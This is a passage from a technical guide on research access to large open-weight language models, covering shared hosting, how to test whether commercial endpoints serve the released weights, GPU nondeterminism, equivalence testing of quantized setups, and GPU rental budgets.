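Researchers can use NNsight to check whether a service has quantized a model, because it can read a copy of the model's parameters as well as its activations. A researcher can save a small block from one weight matrix and compare it with the same block in the published file. For Llama 3.1 405B in BF16, the two blocks should match exactly. If the saved values fall on a coarse grid instead, the service has quantized the model. Checking one block from an attention layer and one from a feed-forward network is a better test than checking either alone, since some software quantizes only part of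 a model.

#### The European pilot

The European counterpart, eDIF, runs the same software at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with 16 researchers from seven countries in May and June 2025. The server had eight RTX A6000 GPUs with 48 GB each, and three models filled their memory.

| Model | Weights at two bytes per parameter | GPUs assigned | Memory of those GPUs |
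|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.25 GB | 1 | 48 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16 GB | 2 | 96 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 141 GB | 5 | 240 GB |

Two models couldn't share a GPU, so GPT-2 small took up a whole GPU while using less than 1% of its memory. The 70-billion-parameter model, which is easy to confuse with R1, was a version of Llama trained on R1's answers. A separate experimental server at a partner university hosted the larger Llama 4 Maverick on eight AMD GPUs.

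Requests ran in order of arrival, and the busiest day had more than 700. Users reported interrupted runs and waits of up to 30 minutes to download activations. Most still found the service useful, and about half estimated that it saved them 10% to 30% of their time. Heithoff and colleagues mention that few users answered the survey, and the reported shares are consistent with only six respondents.

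In August 2025 the eDIF team planned to keep its server running for selected users and was negotiating access to H200 GPUs. A European group that wants to use a model above 70 billion parameters should therefore ask which models eDIF can load before designing a study around the server.

### What commercial endpoints leave out of sight

A commercial endpoint is a web address that accepts a prompt and returns the model's answer. Several companies often serve the same open-weight model, and public institutions have begun to offer similar services. Jamison (2026) reports in *Argonne Unveils AI Inference Service for Research Community* that Argonne National Laboratory in the US launched one in May 2026 with models from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Researchers can use such a service for behavioural evaluations, but it may not give them access to the model's activations.

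Running an evaluation through an endpoint takes a few lines of code instead of weeks of setup. However, the results reflect the whole service, and the weights are only one part of it. The combined effect of differences between services can be large. DeepSeek-V3's GPQA score through Tencent's service was seven points below DeepSeek's own figure.

The provider may have quantized the weights or the KV cache without saying so. It may also add its own instructions to the prompt or format it wrongly, which is a particular risk with K3 and V4 Pro because of their custom code. Either changes the model's behaviour even if the weights are correct. The researcher can check the prompt in a minute by formatting it with the developer's code, counting the tokens, and comparing the result with the count that most endpoints report. If the endpoint reports 60 tokens and the local count is 25, the provider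 has added something.

Providers also batch a user's requests with other people's, so the rounding in the model's calculations depends on texts that the user cannot see or reproduce. Some providers limit the length of answers.

Token probabilities help to uncover such differences, but endpoints that return them usually do so only for the few most likely tokens. This is enough to score a multiple-choice question, but not to measure the probability of a dangerous answer that is too unlikely to be listed.

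### Testing what an endpoint serves

Since sampled answers vary, a different answer to one prompt proves nothing. The researcher has to compare two distributions of answers, one from the endpoint and one from the released weights. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed doing this with a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If $x$ and $x'$ are two answers from the reference, $y$ and $y'$ two from the endpoint, and $k$ scores how similar two answers are, then

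$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

If both sources have the same distribution, answers from different sources resemble each other as much as answers from the same source, and the result is zero.

Suppose a prompt allows only "yes" or "no", and $k$ is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. The released model outputs "yes" 70% of the time and the endpoint 50%. Two answers from the released model then match with probability 0.58, two from the endpoint with probability 0.50, and one from each with probability 0.50. The squared MMD is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08.

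Even when the two sources are identical, the MMD between real samples is rarely exactly zero, so the researcher needs to know how large it gets by chance. One way to find out is to pool the answers, randomly reassign them to the two sources, and recompute the MMD, repeating this many times. Suppose each source gives ten answers, with seven "yes" answers from one and five from the other. Random assignment produces a difference at least this large about 65% of the time, so the test gives no good evidence of a difference between the sources. With 100 answers from each source, 70 "yes" from one and 50 from the other, this happens less than 1% of the time, and the researcher can conclude that the endpoint differs.

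Gao and colleagues used longer answers, compared them position by position with a similarity score, and spread the samples over many prompts. With an average of ten answers per prompt, their test had a median probability of 77% of detecting a range of deliberate changes, including quantization. In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models and found that 11 gave a different distribution of answers from Meta's weights. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, chance alone would produce about one or two failures among 31.

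These results are more than two years old, so they are little help in deciding which provider to trust today, but the method is still useful. Generating the reference answers requires the real weights, but only briefly. In one batch, 250 answers of 50 tokens from Llama 3.1 405B take 50 passes, or about 11 minutes with the weights streamed from ordinary memory.

A failed test doesn't identify the cause, which could be weights stored at lower precision, a wrong chat template or different sampling settings. Moonshot AI's K2 Vendor Verifier, released in 2025, sends the same requests to a vendor and to Moonshot's own service, and checks whether the model calls a tool in the same cases and whether its calls have a valid format. If Moonshot's service calls a tool in 400 of 1,000 requests and the vendor's in 380, with 340 in common, their agreement, measured by the F1 score, is 2 × 340 / (400 + 380),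 or 0.87. Two runs of Moonshot's service would also score below 1 against each other, because its answers are sampled. Moonshot's advice to vendors with poor results included updating the serving software and enforcing the format of tool calls, neither of which changes the weights. The test compares vendors with Moonshot's service rather than with a run of the published files, so researchers who rely on it must also trust that service.

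A provider can easily save money and reduce its risk of being caught by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that tests based on text alone have trouble detecting this. In the yes-or-no example, if one request in ten goes to the altered model, the gap in "yes" answers shrinks from 20 percentage points to two, so detecting it takes about 100 times as many samples.

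Stronger tests are possible when an endpoint returns token probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin and colleagues (2025) request a single output token and average its log-probability over repeated calls. They report detecting changes as small as one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. Their test can show that an endpoint has changed since the first measurement, but not that it served the released model to begin with.

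### Updates in the middle of a study

A provider can change the model behind an endpoint days after the endpoint has passed every test. DeepSeek replaced the preview of V4 Pro with an official version in August 2026, and a provider could make the same switch without changing the model name. If a researcher ran the control prompts before the switch and the treatment prompts after it, the effect of the update would look like an effect of the treatment.

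Mixing the two conditions in random order protects the comparison from a provider's updates, because an update then affects both conditions. Repeating a few fixed prompts every day helps show when a change happened. Researchers should also record the provider, the time of each request and any version identifier in the response.

Open weights make an experiment on a provider's endpoint only partly replicable. After the endpoint closes, another group can still download the model, but not the provider's serving software, hidden instructions or quantized copy. A surprising result that appeared only on that endpoint may then be impossible to explain.

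Automatic model updates can improve safety but make experiments harder to replicate. In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, Bau (2024) counts these updates among the benefits of shared access because a host can react quickly when someone discovers a new risk. A host that updates models automatically should keep the old version available to researchers, or at least announce the date of the change.

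### Who can read the prompts

The host of an ordinary endpoint can read every prompt, because the model needs it as input. This matters for medical records and for evaluations of dangerous knowledge, where the questions may be sensitive. It also matters for unpublished benchmarks, because if the provider keeps the questions and they end up in training data, later models may score well from having seen them. Requests to NDIF also show the host how the experiment is designed.

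Bau argues for neutral hosts partly because people who build on a model are reluctant to hand their data and ideas to a developer who may compete with them. A neutral host isn't a competitor, but it still sees the data. For sensitive work, a contract with a dedicated host may be the practical compromise. According to CDO Magazine's *NIST Seeks Industry Partners to Host Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), the US standards institute NIST was looking for companies to host models for its national security evaluations, so even a government evaluator doesn't necessarily run its own GPUs.

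### Sharing a loaded model

The main argument for shared services is that a research model sits idle most of the time. A group that runs a two-second test and then thinks about the result for ten minutes uses its GPUs less than 1% of the time. If each of the 700 requests on eDIF's busiest day had taken as long as NDIF's 70B patching test, the model would have run for about 28 minutes that day. At that rate, many groups could share one copy, and none would need an engineer to keep it running.

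Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also argue that the lack of such infrastructure has held research back. They examined 184 interpretability papers and found that about 61% of those since February 2023 used models that score below 40% on MMLU, although much better open models existed. The lack of infrastructure is a plausible cause, but small models are also quicker to work with, and a new method often needs hundreds of runs before anyone would want to try it on a large model.

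A shared service works less well when a study needs the machine for days. If jobs run one at a time, a job of several hours delays every other group, so hosts have reason to impose quotas, as eDIF planned to do. The host also chooses the models, and neither NDIF's 2026 lists nor eDIF's pilot included K3. It chooses the software and the opening hours too, and a publicly funded service can lose its grant.

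The same NNsight code runs on NDIF, eDIF or a private node, so a group depends less on any one host. It can develop its experiment on the shared service, save the code with the exact checkpoint name, and repeat the most important result on rented GPUs before publishing it.

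## How to check that a cheaper setup gives the same result

When a group repeats its result on rented GPUs, the numbers will rarely match exactly, even if nothing is wrong. Two runs of the same weights on the same machine can differ, so the group first needs to know how much they differ and why.

### Why two runs of one setup differ

A computer rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. Just above 1, BF16 can represent only multiples of 1/128, or about 0.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If a GPU adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and the total of 1.0043 rounds up to 1.0078. If it starts with 1 + 0.0016, the result rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 still gives 1 after rounding.

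A matrix multiplication adds thousands of products in parallel. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) showed that in the ordinary forward pass of a language model, the kernels add in the same order every time they get the same input. Repeating one multiplication 1,000 times gives identical bits. Varying results in the forward pass are therefore not caused by the GPU's cores finishing in a random order, which is a common explanation.

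The order in which a kernel adds numbers changes with the size of the batch. When there are many tokens, each core can compute whole sums alone. With few tokens, that would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum among several cores and add the parts at the end. Other people's requests on a shared server change the batch size, so they can affect the rounding for a prompt. A batch-invariant kernel avoids this by using the same order for every batch size.

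The hardware can also affect the result. Different types of GPU use different kernels, and their matrix units round differently internally. Changing the number of GPUs changes how many partial sums tensor parallelism combines. According to *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025), batch-invariant kernels do not remove the resulting difference in output.

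### From a rounding error to a different answer

Rounding changes the generated text only where the two most likely tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Both runs always picked the most likely token, so the first continued with "know" and the second with "have". Every later token then depends on different text, and a reasoning model may try another approach to the problem.

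Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times, again with random sampling off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them went on to say that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and the other eight said "New York City".

Near-ties are common enough to affect most long answers. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, compared three types of GPU using models of up to 8 billion parameters. In BF16, changing the GPU shifted the gap between the top two tokens' log-probabilities by a median of 0.063 nats. About 0.6% of tokens have a gap smaller than that, and roughly half of the shifts go in the direction that closes it. If each token therefore has a 0.3% chance of changing, an answer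 of $L$ tokens changes with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.003)^L$$

This is about 45% for 200 tokens and 95% for 1,000. The measured share of problems with different answers ranged from 31% to 100%.

Scores on small benchmarks can change a lot as a result. Yuan and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in 12 settings that differed only in GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Its accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 9 points across the settings. Two settings picked at random would typically differ by about 13 points, or four problems, far more than most losses from careful four-bit quantization. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard deviation was only 1 point. When the model answered each AIME problem 64 times with random sampling, the standard deviation was 0.4 points.

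An MoE model also has near-ties between experts, and Kimi K3's router picks 16 experts in each of 92 layers, or 1,472 choices per token. Sakthivel and colleagues' replay experiment suggests that swapping nearly tied experts does little harm on average, but the swaps probably change a few tokens noticeably while barely changing most.

### What batch-invariant engines cost

With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but these kernels are slower. In a separate test by Thinking Machines Lab with the small model Qwen3-8B, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds with them and 26 seconds with ordinary vLLM. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for the same model in SGLang's deterministic mode. In 50 trials per test, ordinary SGLang gave up to 18 different outputs for a prompt that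 the deterministic mode always answered the same way.

The 2025 version of SGLang's deterministic mode supported only dense models on one or two GPUs, but SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* guide now includes an example with a 30-billion-parameter MoE model. In November 2026, vLLM's *Batch Invariance* guide still described vLLM's batch-invariant mode as a beta. The guide's list of validated models includes DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and the Llama 3.1 series, but not DeepSeek V4 or Kimi K3. DeepSeek has its own batch-invariant kernels for V4, and *DeepSeek-V4* describes their overhead as minimal.

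The slowdown from deterministic output may soon matter less. *CoRun* (2026) finds that matrix multiplication and attention account for most of the lost time, and proposes padding batches so that the engine can use the standard kernels for both. *Detent* (2026) instead controls how the engine chooses between kernels, and claims nearly normal speed. The slowdown can still be severe for workloads that mix deterministic and ordinary requests, though a group that runs only its own jobs doesn't have this problem. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a case in which one request that needed deterministic output cut the throughput of the whole batch by 56%.

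Computing in 32-bit precision also reduces divergence, from over 90% of answers to 2.2% in one of Yuan and colleagues' tests, but it doubles the memory and time needed. Cooper and colleagues keep the weights in BF16 and expand them during the computation, in a fixed order. Their linear layers produced bit-for-bit identical results on all three types of GPU, though nobody appears to have tried this on a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

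A deterministic mode helps a group reproduce its own runs and find bugs, but it can't make a quantized copy's outputs match the original's, since the two have different weights.

### Fixing the conditions

A researcher comparing two setups should hold everything constant except the difference under test. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that the same inputs gave bitwise identical results when the GPU model, the software versions, the attention kernel, the quantization format and its kernel, and the number of GPUs in the tensor split were fixed. The two setups should also use the same checkpoint revision hash, sampling settings, KV cache format and prefix reuse, as well as the same hooks if the study uses any.

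The chat template can cause differences that look like hardware noise. Llama 3.2's template inserts the current date into the prompt. When Cooper and colleagues ran tests past midnight, the new date changed the answers to up to 38% of the problems. The safest method is to convert the prompts to token IDs once, save them, and send the same IDs to both setups.

### Measuring the noise floor

Two runs of the reference setup with the same command may give identical results, because identical batches get identical rounding. The noise floor would then be zero, and every cheaper setup would fail the comparison. The repeated runs should therefore vary whatever the study leaves uncontrolled, usually prompt order and batch size. Three runs are a reasonable minimum, since they give three pairs to compare.

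The cheaper setup also needs a repeat run, because its outputs can vary more from run to run than the original's. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* traces some of this variation to particular kernels for integer weights. Qwen3-8B with GPTQ weights gave deterministic outputs when the researchers switched on vLLM's Marlin kernel.

### Comparing the two setups on the same text

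If each setup generates its own answer, the texts soon diverge, and comparing them token by token becomes meaningless. Cooper and colleagues therefore compare probabilities only up to the first token that differs. To compare predictions across a whole text, a researcher can feed both setups the same saved tokens and record what each predicts at every position. The texts should resemble the study's data. If the study analyses reasoning traces from a quantized copy, the sample should include traces from both the copy and the original, because the copy may generate text that the original rarely would.

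#### Token distributions

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the reference gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$ and the cheaper setup gives it $q_i$, then

$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the reference gives three tokens probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the cheaper setup gives them 60%, 28% and 12%, the divergence is 0.022 nats. In one experiment, Thinking Machines Lab measured about 0.001 between sampling and training software that ran the same weights with different kernels. A researcher should report a high percentile as well as the average, since a few badly affected tokens may barely change an average over half a million.

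#### Activations

At each layer, the relative difference between the reference activation $h_\ell$ and the cheaper setup's activation $h'_\ell$ is

$$e_\ell = \frac{\lVert h'_\ell - h_\ell \rVert}{\lVert h_\ell \rVert}$$

Plotting the difference against layer depth helps find the cause. Rounding errors usually build up gradually. A large difference before the first layer points to different tokens, and a sudden jump in the middle may come from a misplaced hook or a kernel that works differently. Cooper and colleagues used this kind of comparison to explain the one answer that still differed between GPUs in their tests. The inputs to the first layer's attention were identical, but its output on the H100 differed by about 0.00000006, and the difference grew in later layers until one token changed.

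For an MoE model, another useful check is how often both setups route tokens to the same experts. K3 and V4 require comparing every vector that carries the model's state, because the two setups could match in one vector and differ in another.

#### The study's own result

The last comparison uses the measure that the paper reports, because distances between distributions or activations don't show whether a finding still holds. For a probe, this measure is its accuracy on the same prompts. For a steering vector, it is the change in output when the same vector is added at the same strength in both setups. For SAE features, it can be the correlation that Duan used to decide which features survived. For a benchmark score, both setups have to generate their own answers, because running them on saved text doesn't show whether the cheaper copy reasons for longer or gets cut off more often. The researcher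 should then compare output lengths and flipped answers along with the score, over several samples per question.

### Testing for equivalence

A result of "no significant difference" on a small sample is weak evidence that two setups agree. An equivalence test instead checks whether the data rule out every difference large enough to matter.

Before seeing the results, the researcher chooses the largest acceptable difference, $\delta$, based on the claim being tested. If a probe beats a simpler method by eight points, the conclusion would still hold after a three-point loss, but a paper about a two-point improvement needs a much smaller $\delta$. It should not be below the noise floor, because the reference setup would then fail when compared with itself.

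The standard procedure consists of two one-sided tests, one against a difference of $-\delta$ and one against $+\delta$. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the two. Suppose $b$ of $n$ prompts are right only in the cheaper setup and $c$ only in the reference. The difference in accuracy, reference minus cheaper setup, and its approximate interval are

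$$d = \frac{c-b}{n}, \qquad d \pm 1.645\,\frac{\sqrt{\,b+c-(c-b)^2/n\,}}{n}$$

Using the same prompts in both setups is much more efficient than drawing two separate samples, because prompts on which the setups agree affect the uncertainty only by increasing $n$. If the setups have the same true accuracy and disagree on a share $q$ of the prompts, the test needs about $8.6\,q/\delta^2$ prompts to succeed 80% of the time, where $\delta$ is the margin. With 5% disagreement, that is about 480 prompts for a margin of three percentage points and 4,300 for a margin of one.

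### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a group trains a probe on a four-bit copy of Llama 3.1 405B to detect requests for help with fraud. The probe classifies 91% of 10,000 new prompts correctly, compared with 83% for a classifier that uses only the text. The group wants to claim that the probe also works on the released BF16 model, and sets an accuracy margin of three percentage points in advance.

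The group picks 500 of the new prompts at random, averaging 200 tokens each. Each run over these 100,000 tokens streams the BF16 weights through one H100 and takes about four minutes once the weights are in ordinary memory. The group runs the reference three times with different batch sizes and applies the probe without changing its weights or threshold. All the numbers in the table are invented too.

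| Measure | Between reference runs | Four-bit copy against reference |
|---|---|---|
| Average KL divergence, nats per token | 0.0005 | 0.020 |
| Same most likely token | 99.2% | 95.5% |
| Relative difference in activations at the probe's layer | 0.8% | 12% |
| Same verdict from the probe | 499 of 500 | 476 of 500 |

The four-bit copy clearly differs from the released model, with a KL divergence 40 times the noise floor. But the probe is right on 455 prompts with the copy and 449 with the reference. On 15 prompts it is right only with the copy, and on 9 only with the reference. The difference in accuracy (reference minus copy) is −1.2 points, and its 90% interval, −2.8 to +0.4, is within the three-point margin. The group can claim that the probe works about equally well on the released model, but not that it would give the same verdict on a particular prompt, since 24 verdicts changed.

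With only 100 prompts, the group might have found three answered correctly only with the copy and two only with the reference. That difference isn't significant either, but its interval runs from −4.7 to +2.7 points, so a loss of more than three points would still be possible, and the group would have to run more prompts.

If the probe had failed, the next step would be to train a new one on reference activations from a separate sample. If the new probe worked, the group could publish it, but not the old one, as a tool for the released model.

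### When no reference run is affordable

A reference run on one small sample takes far less compute than a full study, so it is worth trying to arrange one. A day on a borrowed machine may be enough, and a shared service that hosts the released weights can run a probe on a few hundred prompts.

Failing that, a researcher can compare two cheaper setups, such as a two-bit and a three-bit copy of K3. If the result changes between them, it will probably change again at the released precision. If it stays the same, that is mild evidence that it holds at the released precision, because both copies may share an error. The researcher can also run the whole procedure on a smaller model from the same family, comparing the original with a copy quantized by the same method. This shows whether this kind of result is sensitive to quantization, but not what happens in the larger model.

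Researchers can partly check the cheaper setup's outputs against a commercial endpoint that returns token probabilities, provided the endpoint has passed a test against the released weights or a trusted service.

If there is no reference to compare against, the paper should limit its claim to the copy it used, with a title such as "A refusal direction in a 2.5-bit copy of Kimi K3". Publishing the token IDs and the probe or steering vector lets a group with more hardware run the comparison later.

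### What to report

A paper that relies on a cheaper setup should give enough detail for someone else to repeat both the study and the check:

- the repository and revision hash of the checkpoint, and for a converted copy, the software and calibration text used to make it
- the prompts as token IDs, or the exact template with any date it inserts
- the serving engine or research library with its version, the attention and quantization kernels, and whether batch invariance and prefix reuse were on
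- the precision of the activations and the KV cache
- the type and number of GPUs, how the software split the model, and the batch size
- the sampling settings, seeds, token limit, number of runs and share of truncated answers
- the exact tensors that the study read or changed
- the noise floor, with what varied between the repeated runs
- the size of the reference sample, the differences found in it, and the interval for the study's main result
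- the acceptable difference, and whether the researchers set it before the comparison

For scores based on generated answers, Yuan and colleagues recommend running the test several times with random sampling and reporting the average accuracy and answer length with error bars. Even without random sampling, a single run in BF16 gives only one of the many answers the same weights could have given.

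## What a research project costs

Repeated runs, reference runs and extra samples all use GPU time that someone has to pay for. The cost of a study on rented machines is

$$\text{cost} = N \times p \times (h_{\text{load}} + h_{\text{debug}} + h_{\text{run}} + h_{\text{idle}}) + \text{storage}$$

where $N$ is the number of GPUs and $p$ the price of one GPU for an hour. The loading hours include any time the GPUs wait for a download, and the storage covers the weights and the saved activations. The provider charges the same for an idle hour as for a busy one. People tend to budget for $h_{\text{run}}$, but the experiment itself takes well under half of the hours in the first two budgets below.

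### Rental prices in late 2026

Providers rent GPUs in three ways. On-demand machines are rented by the hour, and the customer can keep them for as long as needed. Reserved machines cost less, but the customer commits to a month or more. Interruptible machines, also called spot or preemptible, are cheaper still, but the provider can take them back at short notice.

The table gives prices in dollars per GPU-hour before tax. The dated prices come from CoreWeave (4 December 2026), Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* and Verda (both 25 November), and Lambda's *AI cloud pricing* (15 October). Hyperstack's price list and Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing* are undated, so their prices are less certain.

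| Provider | Type of rental | H100 | H200 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | On-demand | 8.07 | 8.14 | 14.38 | 18.80 |
| CoreWeave | Interruptible | 2.78 | 2.96 | 5.01 | 5.40 |
| Nebius | On-demand | 4.50 | 5.40 | 8.50 | 9.50 |
| Nebius | Interruptible, from | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Verda | On-demand | 4.94 | 6.44 | 9.14 | 11.69 |
| Verda | Interruptible | 2.47 | 3.22 | 4.57 | 5.85 |
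| Lambda | On-demand, one 8-GPU node | 3.99 | – | 6.69 | – |
| Lambda | 16 linked GPUs, two weeks or more | 6.16 | – | 9.86 | – |
| Hyperstack | On-demand | – | – | 6.00 | 7.40 |
| Hyperstack | Reserved, from | 2.72 | 2.79 | 5.10 | – |
| Runpod | On-demand | – | 5.29 | 7.99 | 8.99 |

The choice of provider can affect cost more than the choice of GPU. An on-demand B300 costs about twice as much at CoreWeave as at Nebius, yet CoreWeave's interruptible B300s are cheaper than any provider's on-demand B300s. Nebius lists very low interruptible prices, but these are only starting prices and can change as often as every 15 minutes.

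Reserving a node rarely saves money on a short project. Verda takes 2% off for a one-month commitment, 8% for one year and 25% for two years. A group that needs a node for 60 hours would have to pay for a full month, or 730 hours, to get the 2% discount.

Prices have also risen quickly. In May 2026, Nebius charged $2.95 an hour for an H100 and $6.10 for a B300, and both prices rose by more than half in the next six months. CoreWeave's price for eight B200s rose from $68.80 an hour in an earlier price list, *Instance Pricing*, to $115.04 in December. A grant budgeted at Nebius' May prices would buy about 35% fewer hours than planned in November, so applicants should leave a margin.

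### Paying before the first token

Hyperstack published an itemized bill for starting Kimi K3 on 28 July 2026. The company used 32 interruptible H100s, which together cost $64 an hour (on-demand would have cost $80), and the model was ready after about 52 minutes.

| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up four nodes | 8 min | $8.53 |
| Downloading the weights | 32 min | $34.13 |
| Checking the files | under 1 min | $1.07 |
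| Loading and starting the model | 11 min | $11.73 |
| Total | about 52 min | $55.46 |

The download accounts for more than 60% of the bill, although the GPUs are idle during it. Each of the four nodes downloaded its own copy of the 1.56 TB checkpoint, and Hyperstack deleted the copies along with the machines, so the next session would have to start with another download.

NVIDIA allows much more time in its recipe for the preview of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Downloading the 865 GB takes 1.5 to 3 hours, and the first launch can take up to about 90 minutes. At Nebius' on-demand prices, those 90 minutes cost $65 on eight H200s and $102 on eight B200s. If the GPUs also sit idle during the download, the total is $130 to $194 on the H200s and $204 to $306 on the B200s.

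It is much cheaper to download the files to a shared disk with a small CPU machine before renting the GPUs. The CPU machine costs less than a dollar for a few hours, while a 32-minute download on eight idle B300s costs about $41. Storing K3's weights on Nebius' shared disks costs about $116 a month, so keeping them there is worthwhile for a group that expects to start the model three or more times a month. The disk has to be in the same region as the GPUs.

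Idle time can cost far more than loading. Nebius bills by the second and charges only for the disks of a stopped machine, not its GPUs, but someone has to remember to stop it. Eight B300s left running from six on Friday evening to nine on Monday morning cost $4,788. If the machine is stopped, though, the same GPUs may not be available on Monday.

### Three example budgets

The hours in these budgets are plausible assumptions for a group that has used large models before, but not these ones. The first two columns use Nebius' on-demand prices and include a month of its shared storage. The third uses Lambda's price of $4.09 per GPU for a machine with four H100s and a large local disk.

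| | Probe study, Llama 3.1 405B | Reasoning evaluation, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4-bit study, Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 8 H200s | 8 B300s | 4 H100s |
| Price per hour | $43.20 | $76.00 | $16.36 |
| Loading | 2 h, $86 | 4 h, $304 | 2 h, $33 |
| Debugging | 10 h, $432 | 24 h, $1,824 | 10 h, $164 |
| Main runs | 3 h, $130 | 19.5 h, $1,482 | 40 h, $654 |
| Repeats after errors | 3 h, $130 | 3.5 h, $266 | – |
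| Reference run | – | – | 4 h, $65 |
| Idle | 6 h, $259 | 12 h, $912 | 10 h, $164 |
| Storage | $109 | $138 | included |
| Total | $1,146 | $4,926 | $1,080 |

#### A probe study on Llama 3.1 405B

The group runs 10,000 texts of 500 tokens each through the BF16 model and saves 655 GB of residual stream activations from four layers. Processing the 5 million tokens takes almost three hours with plain PyTorch hooks and whole layers on each GPU.

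Doubling the debugging time would add $432, while doubling the dataset would add $308, including the extra storage. Renting the same H200s from CoreWeave would add $526. Writing and testing the code on Llama 3.1 8B first, on a single cheap GPU, saves money by reducing the debugging time on the H200s.

Offloading is by far the cheapest way to run this study on rented hardware. Lambda's machine with one H100 costs $4.29 an hour and has a 2.75 TiB local disk, enough for the weights and the saved activations. The layer-by-layer loop takes the same three hours of GPU computing, and reading the weights from disk adds less than 14 minutes even at 1 GB per second. If debugging takes twice as long as on the H200s, the job might take 34 hours and cost $146.

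That machine has only 225 GiB of ordinary memory, so the weights have to stay on disk. Rented machines usually come with a fixed amount of ordinary memory per GPU, about 200 GB in Nebius' case. A researcher who wants to keep 810 GB of weights in ordinary memory therefore has to rent four or more GPUs. Offloading to memory makes more sense for groups that already own a large server.

NDIF also hosts this model, and an eligible group could use it for free. If the group trains its probes on NDIF's server, it also avoids downloading the activations, which would take three hours at 60 MB per second.

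#### A reasoning evaluation of Kimi K3.1 Pro

The group samples two answers to each of 500 questions. The answers average 20,000 tokens each, for a total of 20 million. The group then replays 100 of the traces and saves activations from ten layers, which takes another 287 GB.

The total depends most on generation speed, which is also the least certain number. Lambda measured 298 output tokens per second for K3 on 16 B200s, with 32 requests in progress and about 8,000 prompt tokens in each. The budget assumes 300 tokens per second on one B300 node, so generating the answers takes 18.5 hours. The assumed speed is probably cautious because the questions are short. Even a single conversation reaches 111 tokens per second on eight GB300s, according to vLLM figures that Hyperstack quotes. At 1,000 tokens per second the project would cost about $1,170 less, and at 100 it would cost $3,344 more.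 Measuring the speed for an hour before the main run costs $76.

Saving the activations adds only about an hour of computing. Most of its cost is in the debugging line, because the group has to get hooks working on an architecture that few research tools support. A group that needs only text could skip much of that debugging.

The project could also drop the node. The same answers would cost about $200 through Moonshot AI's own service, or $120 as a batch job. Alternatively, the project could buy the traces there and rent GPUs only for the replay, which would reduce the total to about $3,450. This works only if the service returns the complete reasoning and passes a test against the released weights.

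Offloading is too slow to generate the answers. Even at 12 tokens per second, the upper limit for a hybrid machine with typical server memory, 20 million tokens would take 19 days. One H100 could run just the replay by streaming in the layers, but someone would have to write the streaming loop for K3.1 Pro's unusual layers.

Interruptible GPUs suit this project because the group can save each answer as soon as it is complete. At CoreWeave's prices, 63 hours cost $2,722 interruptible and $9,475 on-demand. Interruptions reduce the saving, since the software has to reload the model each time. If the provider took the machine back after every three hours of work and restarting took an hour, restarts would take up a quarter of the rental time, but the interruptible node would still be much cheaper.

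#### A 4-bit study with a reference run

A four-bit copy of Llama 3.1 405B takes about 215 GB and fits on four H100s. The same 62 hours of work with the BF16 weights on eight H200s would cost $2,678, so quantization saves more than half, even with the cost of the reference run included.

The reference run can use the same four-GPU Lambda machine, which has 900 GiB of ordinary memory, enough for the 810 GB of BF16 weights. The software can stream the weights through one of the GPUs. Three passes over 100,000 tokens take about 12 minutes, and most of the four hours is spent downloading the weights and getting the comparison to work. An eligible group could also run the reference on NDIF for free. A group with its own four-bit setup would pay only for the reference, about $65 on the Lambda machine or $173 on eight rented H200s.

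The result of the comparison affects this budget more than any price does. If the finding doesn't hold for the released weights, the group may have to repeat the 40 hours of experiments on H200s, which adds $1,728. The group should therefore run a first comparison on pilot data, before the main experiments, and the final one at the end.

### When self-hosting K3.1 Pro breaks even

K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026), a guide by the billing company Solvimon, which checked the prices on 25 November. The newspaper Metro Libre gives the same figures. The older K3 costs $3 and $15. Moonshot AI's *Model Pricing* lists batch jobs at 60% of the standard price.

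Let $P$ be the hourly price of all the rented GPUs and $k$ the number of input tokens per output token. A rented copy then matches the token price when it generates

$$r = \frac{10^6 \times P}{3600 \times (10 + 2k)}$$

output tokens per second, every second that the machine is rented.

| Hardware | Price per hour | Break-even speed, very short prompts | Break-even speed, four input tokens per output token |
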